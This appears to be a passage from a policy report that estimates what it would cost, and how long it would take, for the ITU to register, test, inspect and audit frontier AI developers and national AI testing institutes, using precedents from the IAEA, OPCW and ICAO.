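The estimate also includes computers for repeating parts of training runs. A developer won't want its model or data to leave the building, so each data centre gets a separate set of 64 chips that both sides have checked. A server with eight chips costs CHF 400,000, so each set costs CHF 3.2 million, spread over five years.

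| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 30 | 400 |
| Developers | 10 | 30 |
| Visits a year | 100 | 920 |
| Inspector-days on site | 2,000 | 18,400 |
| Inspectors | 50 | 460 |
| Inspectors and support, per year | CHF 23 million | CHF 209 million |
| Checking computers, per year | CHF 19 million | CHF 256 million |
| **Total per year** | **CHF 42 million** | **CHF 465 million** |

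Without the checking computers, the low case would cost more than the ITU's whole Standardization Sector, and states would have to raise their contributions by 20 per cent. With them, the increase would be 37 per cent. The high case would cost almost three times the ITU's present budget. AI specialists earn more than nuclear inspectors, so even these estimates may be too low.

Twice-yearly visits are also modest compared with MIRI's draft, which calls for continuous verification on site and cites the two resident inspectors that the US nuclear regulator places in each commercial power plant. Keeping one inspector at a data centre day and night takes at least five people. That would require 150 inspectors in the low case and 2,000 in the high case, and the higher figure is nearly six times the number the IAEA has.

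#### Do a few sites make inspection cheap?

Supporters of AI inspection can point out that 30 data centres are very few compared with the IAEA's 1,300 locations, and that the companies that own them could easily afford an inspection fee. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so a data centre with 100,000 of them would hold over $3 billion worth of chips. Two visits a year would cost about CHF 455,000, less than 0.02 per cent of the price of the chips.

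The usual reply is that trade secrets and national security make each visit far more expensive than one would expect from the inspectors' salaries. The estimate partly supports this, since nearly half of the low-case total goes on computers that are needed only because developers don't want data to leave the site. Inspections can also be expensive for the operator. If inspectors required a company to switch off 100,000 chips that it could otherwise rent out at $2 an hour each, it would lose $4.8 million a day, while the visit would cost the inspectorate about $285,000.

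A model with a trillion parameters fits on an ordinary portable drive, and a thief who obtained it would have the product of the whole training run. Inspectors from a rival country would therefore attract suspicion even if they behaved perfectly. MIRI's draft forbids inspectors to remove storage devices or data, and it allows more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites. These limits protect secrets, but they make inspection weakest at military and intelligence data centres, where foreign governments might have the most to worry about.

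Efforts to establish arms control inspections have both succeeded and failed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts that the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because it feared for its trade secrets. The treaty still has no inspections. The US chemical industry, by contrast, helped design the inspections that the OPCW now carries out. Its companies had learned from trial visits that they could cover sensitive equipment or agree in advance on what inspectors would see. Uranium enrichment plants likewise let inspectors into their centrifuge halls without revealing how the centrifuges work.

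These cases suggest that inspection is still possible under secrecy, though slower and more expensive, provided that companies help to work out the procedure early. Trial inspections of only the largest clusters, at two or three willing data centres, would be a sensible start. They would also replace some of the guesses in the estimate with real costs.

The advantage of having few sites may not last. If all 20.2 million chips were in clusters of 100,000, there would be 202 clusters. There would be 2,020 if each had 10,000 chips, and 20,200 if each had 1,000. As developers learn to get the same performance from less compute, smaller clusters become able to do what only the largest can do today. If the compute needed keeps halving every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated in 2024, a result that takes 100,000 chips now would take 12,500 in two years. An inspectorate would then have to visit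 many more sites or leave more of them uninspected.

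## Ways to supply the missing capacity

The ITU secretariat has no team that tests frontier models, and even a small inspectorate would cost the ITU about CHF 42 million a year. The secretariat could hire the people it lacks, or rely on laboratories, governments or experts who already have the skills. The table compares five arrangements and gives the percentage by which states would have to raise the contributory unit to cover the ITU's own costs.

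| Arrangement | Who does the work | Who pays | What the ITU must add | Yearly cost to the ITU | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house department | ITU staff | Member states | 36 people for registry and testing, 50 more for inspection | CHF 14.4–21.4 million (13–19%), or at least CHF 56.4 million (50%) with inspection | Pay, secrecy, reluctant payers |
| Fees on developers | Most likely ITU staff | Developers | The same staff, a billing system and start-up money | As above, but developers cover it | Few payers, and no power to bill them |
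| Accredited laboratories | Private laboratories | Developers | 8 people | CHF 2.4–4.0 million (2–4%) | Laboratories can't demand a model |
| National institutes | Governments' own testers | Their governments | 10 people to audit the institutes | CHF 2.8–4.9 million (2–4%) | Other states may not trust the results |
| Separate expert body | Experts with their own technical staff | States or donors that fund the body | 6 people | CHF 1.6 million (1.4%) | The experts need testers too |

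### A department of its own

A registry that checks declarations and a unit that tests models for cyber attack capabilities would together need 36 people. They would cost CHF 14.4 million a year at ordinary ITU pay, or CHF 21.4 million if the specialists earned twice as much. If the small inspectorate were added to them, the department would have at least 86 people, probably more than the Standardization Bureau has for all its work, and the contributory unit would rise from CHF 318,000 to about CHF 477,000.

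An in-house team could use the same methods for every developer and carry what it learned from one model to the next. A government with no testers of its own would get the same report as the United States, which no other arrangement offers as directly.

Paying for the missing capacity would be difficult. Large payers could cancel out a 13 per cent increase in the unit price by taking fewer units. They couldn't fully cancel out a 50 per cent increase that way, but a conference would first have to approve it, and members have kept the unit price the same for twenty years.

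Secrecy is an even harder problem. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) write in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that technical secrets would probably spread if an international body examined the most advanced companies. Staff would learn about algorithms and training methods, and thieves could copy the body's records. A government with leading developers might therefore keep the ITU's testers out, however good they were.

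### Charging the developers

Developers, rather than governments, could pay for the department. With 15 new models a year, registration and testing would cost about CHF 960,000 per model, or CHF 1.4 million with better-paid specialists. If ten developers also shared the cost of the small inspectorate, each would pay about CHF 5.6 million a year in total. The companies could afford this, as it is roughly 0.2 per cent of the price of 100,000 H100 chips.

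As with a registry fee, the ITU could count on funding from developers only if governments made payment a condition of selling a model, or paid the ITU themselves and recovered the cost at home.

With so few payers, the income would also be fragile. If half of the ten developers were American and the US government told them not to pay, the ITU would lose half of this income and still owe its staff their salaries. A reserve equal to a year's costs would give the ITU time to find other funding, but someone would have to fund it.

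The ITU would also need money before it collected its first fee. A year's salaries for the registry and testing staff, plus secure premises, would cost about CHF 10 million, nearly as much as the ITU's 2025 surplus. Fees are a reasonable way to fund an overseer that governments have already agreed to create, but they don't supply expertise.

### Accredited laboratories

Outside laboratories could supply the expertise, and the ITU would recognize those that test competently. This would extend its existing programme for telecom equipment. The estimate in the table covers six technical staff, a lawyer, an administrator and CHF 300,000 a year for travel and comparison tests. Developers would pay the laboratories, probably CHF 0.7–1.1 million per model if the work cost as much as it would at the ITU.

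Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) suggest a similar scheme for the UK in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) would help set requirements for firms that test AI, and the UK Accreditation Service would certify the firms that meet them. The ITU could accept certificates from national accreditation bodies instead of doing much of this work itself.

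The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes one body to both accredit and fund evaluators. It argues that safety claims rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from firms they choose. This overlooks government institutes but is a fair description of the commercial market.

An accredited laboratory still can't make a developer hand over a model, and accreditation adds no inspectors. Capable laboratories are also likely to be in countries that already have strong AI industries. If all the recognized laboratories were American or British, governments elsewhere might reasonably question whether the ITU's approval added anything.

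### National institutes that share results

Government institutes already test frontier models, and ten bodies cooperate in a network set up in November 2024. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

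So far the network has worked mainly on methods. In its first joint exercise, in November 2024, institutes ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to see how small differences in method changed the results. Anyone can download that model, so no developer had to share a non-public one. Later exercises covered several languages and AI agents.

The members met in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they completed their first guidance on best practice. The guidance covers choosing what to measure, making scores comparable, getting a model to perform at its best, and keeping adequate logs, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It is also meant for outside evaluators, so an ITU scheme for accrediting laboratories could start from it. The members' next task is further guidance, especially on AI agents.

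Individual institutes have published related advice. Canada's argues for disclosing a test's purpose and method but withholding weapons data, cyber datasets and ways around a model's safeguards. France's recommends starting with light tests and going deeper only if they show something relevant to a decision. That would suit a small budget, but AISI has warned that cheap tests may understate cyber risks, so a reassuring first result could be wrong.

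#### Would other states trust the results?

Even if the EU's seat counts for all 27 of its members, the network covers only 35 of the ITU's 194 member states. China, India and all of Latin America are outside it, and Kenya is the only African member. The US centre has said that it will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network (NIST (2026)). The centre also assesses Chinese models, and many governments would hesitate to accept a harsh finding about one of those models without independent confirmation.

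Outsiders would probably trust a result more if they could repeat it. Any competent university can check a published test of a downloadable model, but outsiders can't repeat a secret test of an unreleased one, so other states would have to trust the institute that ran it. They might trust the result more if two institutes with different interests tested the same model and agreed, but developers are unlikely to give every institute a copy.

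The institutes can lose access to models. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until US agencies had reviewed them. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) says the request was meant to ensure that US systems were secure first. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter explanation: "Because they're American companies".

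The request lasted 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relays a newspaper report that the administration then let developers share models with Britain again. If an institute needs six weeks to test a model, a 17-day delay would use up 40 per cent of that time. If the US can interrupt a close ally's access to models, the ITU should expect interruptions at least as long.

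### Auditing governments, as in aviation

The ITU could make national results more credible by checking the institutes that produce them. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), also a UN agency, has done something similar since 1999 by auditing the government authorities that inspect airlines, rather than the airlines themselves. ICAO says that by January 2025 its audits had covered 187 states, which oversee 99 per cent of international air traffic.

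#### How an audit works

A government first describes its aviation sector and its regulator online. ICAO uses this to decide how many auditors to send and for how long. The auditors then work through standard questions in eight areas, including aviation law, pilot licensing, airworthiness and accident investigation. They want evidence that the regulator applies its rules, such as inspection records and proof that inspectors are qualified. The main score is:

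**Effective implementation (%) = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100**

A state that satisfies 480 of 700 applicable questions scores about 69 per cent, the average in the audits of 2022 to 2024.

Each unsatisfactory answer leads to a finding, and the government prepares a plan to correct the problem. ICAO later checks the correction by reviewing documents or visiting again. Between audits, ICAO can demand information, and a government that doesn't answer properly risks a new finding.

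ICAO declares a "significant safety concern" if a government lets an airline or airport operate below minimum standards and this creates an immediate risk. It sends the details to all member states, which decide for themselves whether to act. ICAO can also help the government fix the problems. According to Trager and colleagues, after ICAO's 2016 audit of the Kyrgyz Republic, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States joined its staff in training officials there.

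ICAO borrows much of its auditing expertise from governments. Its *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* says that demand for audits exceeds what its staff can handle. ICAO had 114 auditors on its roster at the end of 2024, and governments nominate experts to join it. Countries including China, France, Saudi Arabia and the United States also lend specialists for longer periods. With them, ICAO carried out almost 100 audits and follow-up activities in three years. Governments postponed ten others.

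After 25 years of ICAO audits, many aviation regulators are still weak at resolving known safety problems. The average score for this was only 57 per cent, and 63 per cent of states lacked enough staff to regulate airports. Some authorities' guidance for inspectors of air navigation services copied ICAO's audit questions instead of explaining what to check. An AI regulator could prepare for an audit in the same superficial way.

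#### The proposal for AI

Trager and colleagues propose a new International AI Organization to certify states in this way. It would check whether a government had adopted agreed rules for frontier AI and could enforce them. They suggest that governments license models trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. National regulators would deal with the companies, so the international staff would see far fewer secrets.

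Certified states would enforce the scheme through trade. They would refuse to import products that contain AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states chips. To keep its own certificate, a state would have to put these restrictions into law. Governments often fail to punish treaty violations because each hopes another will take on the burden. Under this scheme, punishment would happen by default, and governments would have to cooperate to stop it.

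The mechanism would probably work well against a small country that wants access to large markets. It would work less well against the United States, because most other countries depend on American AI and would hurt themselves by banning it. The report acknowledges that the departure of one key market could set off a cascade that weakens or ends the agreement.

Small states could ask the organization to monitor companies for them. This would spare them the cost of a regulator, but the organization would need the kind of technical staff the ITU lacks.

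#### What it would take at the ITU

If the ITU audited ten governments or institutes every two years, or five a year, it would need a roster of about 17 outside experts, based on ICAO's ratio of auditors to activities. It would also need eight technical staff and two administrators, at CHF 2.8 million a year, or CHF 4.9 million if the technical staff earned double. Auditors would check whether an institute has a legal right to see models, enough qualified testers, a sealed test network, and a record of following up on what it finds. They could do most of this without access to a model.

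An audit of this kind assesses the institute that tests a model rather than the model itself, and a well-run institute can still miss a dangerous ability. ICAO similarly warns that its findings don't show whether a particular airline is safe. The ITU's staff would also have to judge powerful members, some of which might refuse to be audited. But the secretariat could plausibly learn this work, since much of it consists of questionnaires, documents and negotiations with governments.

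### Experts whom the ITU supports but doesn't employ

In the fifth arrangement, a separate body makes the technical judgements and the ITU organizes that body's work. The ITU and two other UN offices already do this for the International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity and assess existing research.

The ITU's work for the panel is mostly organizational, so its staff don't need to be able to write the panel's annual report themselves. In its March 2026 report, the ITU said it had taken an active part in the selection process and was helping the co-chairs set up working groups. The panel first met online on 3 March, with a meeting in Madrid planned for April and its first annual report due in July.

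The ITU and UNESCO also coordinate the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss AI with companies, researchers and others. Before its first meeting, the two agencies consulted governments and outside groups and opened a website for written submissions. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, ran the process with the ITU's support. The Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026 and will reconvene in New York in May 2027, according to the ITU.

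An oversight body could use the same division of labour. Its experts might decide which model abilities to test, choose laboratories and interpret the results, while the ITU ran the registry's filing system, arranged meetings and translated reports. This would cost the ITU about CHF 1.6 million a year, made up of CHF 200,000 for meetings and systems and the rest for six ordinary staff. The body could set its own salaries if states created it outside the UN pay system.

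The UN panel is a limited precedent because it reviews research, which part-time members can do using public sources. Testing needs full-time engineers, compute and access to unreleased models. If the new body did its own testing, it would still need the CHF 10.5–16.1 million that a testing unit costs. Without that money, its experts would depend on national institutes and developers for evidence.

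Shared responsibility could also slow decisions. Three offices already support the UN panel and the Dialogue. If a developer reported a stolen model at night, a body with several secretariats would need a clear rule about which one should respond.

### Who should host AI oversight?

Supporters of the ITU can point to its near-universal membership. They can also argue that a new agency would need a treaty, which governments can take decades to ratify, as with the nuclear test ban. In July, Secretary-General Bogdan-Martin called international cooperation "our most powerful tool" for meeting digital challenges. But when she asked for more money in March, it was for AI for Good, standards and the Dialogue, not for supervisory powers.

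The ITU's broad membership is most valuable if oversight has to be legitimate in countries that have no frontier developers but will be affected by the results. It is less useful for handling secrets, because every member expects equal treatment.

Trager and colleagues favour a new organization and doubt that it should belong to the UN. Nuclear powers share an interest in stopping other countries from getting the bomb, which makes the IAEA easier to govern. The leading powers have no equally strong common interest in AI, and each could use an inspector to learn about the others' companies. Trager and colleagues suggest an independent non-profit or a public-private partnership instead. They would also consider reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology.

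A few governments could start such an organization and admit others later. Trager, Kreps and Harack say in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the proposal, that a very partial agreement among a few major players might be enough. Being able to start small is the organization's main advantage over the ITU, where a small group would have to persuade a conference of 194 members. But a small group would find it harder to win acceptance from the states it left out.

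Cihon, Maas and Kemp's *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) compares one central institution with several. A central body can be more efficient and carry more political weight, and it can stop countries from shopping around for the weakest rules. It can also be slow and brittle, and it may have to weaken its rules to get everyone to join. The paper concludes that locking in a badly designed institution could be worse than leaving the work divided.

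A 2023 survey of options by Lewis Ho and colleagues describes four separate institutions. One would build scientific consensus, another would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a third would widen access to AI, and a fourth would carry out safety research. The UN panel, the ITU's study groups and the institutes' network already divide much of the work in a similar way.

The Trump administration rejects international control altogether. Its best argument is that American agencies can test American models in classified facilities without exposing them to foreign governments, and can share results with allies when they choose. This protects secrets better than any of the other proposals, but it gives the rest of the world no say over models that may affect it and no way to check the American testers' findings.

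Dividing the work seems the safest choice while governments disagree about what the rules should be. If a laboratory scheme failed, for instance, the registry could continue. The main danger is that each body would assume another was watching a particular developer. To prevent this, someone would need to keep a complete list of models and who had tested them, which the ITU could do fairly cheaply.

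### How long it would take to build

Germany started its AI security institute quickly because the first staff already worked for the government. It decided to create the institute on 8 June 2026, and by early August a "nucleus" drawn from its cybersecurity and network agencies was at work, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026). The institute's permanent legal form and the full scope of its work were still undecided. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) reports that four cities were competing to host it.

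Britain's institute is a better guide to how long it takes to reach full strength. It has taken three years, since November 2023, to reach its present size, with special recruitment arrangements and a budget about six times the cost of the ITU's minimum testing unit. The ITU would hire fewer people, but its rules would make hiring slower.

Inspectorates need longer to prepare. The OPCW had four years between the signing of the chemical weapons treaty in 1993 and the date it took effect in 1997, and began inspecting within weeks. It knew in advance which treaty it would enforce and had much more mature methods than AI inspectors have today.

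These cases suggest the following times, counted from the day the ITU has both a mandate and the money.

| Function | Likely time | What would take longest |
|---|---|---|
| Secretariat for an expert body | Under a year | Choosing the experts |
| Registry that stores declarations | 1–2 years | Agreeing on the form and building a secure system |
| Accrediting laboratories or auditing institutes | 2–3 years | Agreeing on the criteria and training assessors |
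| Cyber testing unit | 3–4 years | Hiring, secure premises and developers' consent |
| Small inspectorate | 5 years or more | A treaty and reliable methods |

Hiring a head and then a team for the testing unit could take 15 months at the World Food Programme's pace. Building the premises and test tasks might take another year, and trial tests and access agreements several more months. A single developer that refused to cooperate could extend this timeline indefinitely.

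The ITU's calendar could delay the start of this work by years. If states had to wait for the 2030 Plenipotentiary Conference to raise the contributory unit, which sets member states' dues, starting in 2032, the testing unit would be ready around 2035. If the Council approved voluntary funding in 2027, the testing unit could be ready around 2031, but it would then depend on donors.

The ITU could start sooner by following Germany's example and borrowing staff. Perhaps as early as 2028, a dozen people on loan from five or six national institutes could run a trial audit at one willing institute, or have two laboratories test the same downloadable model and compare their results.
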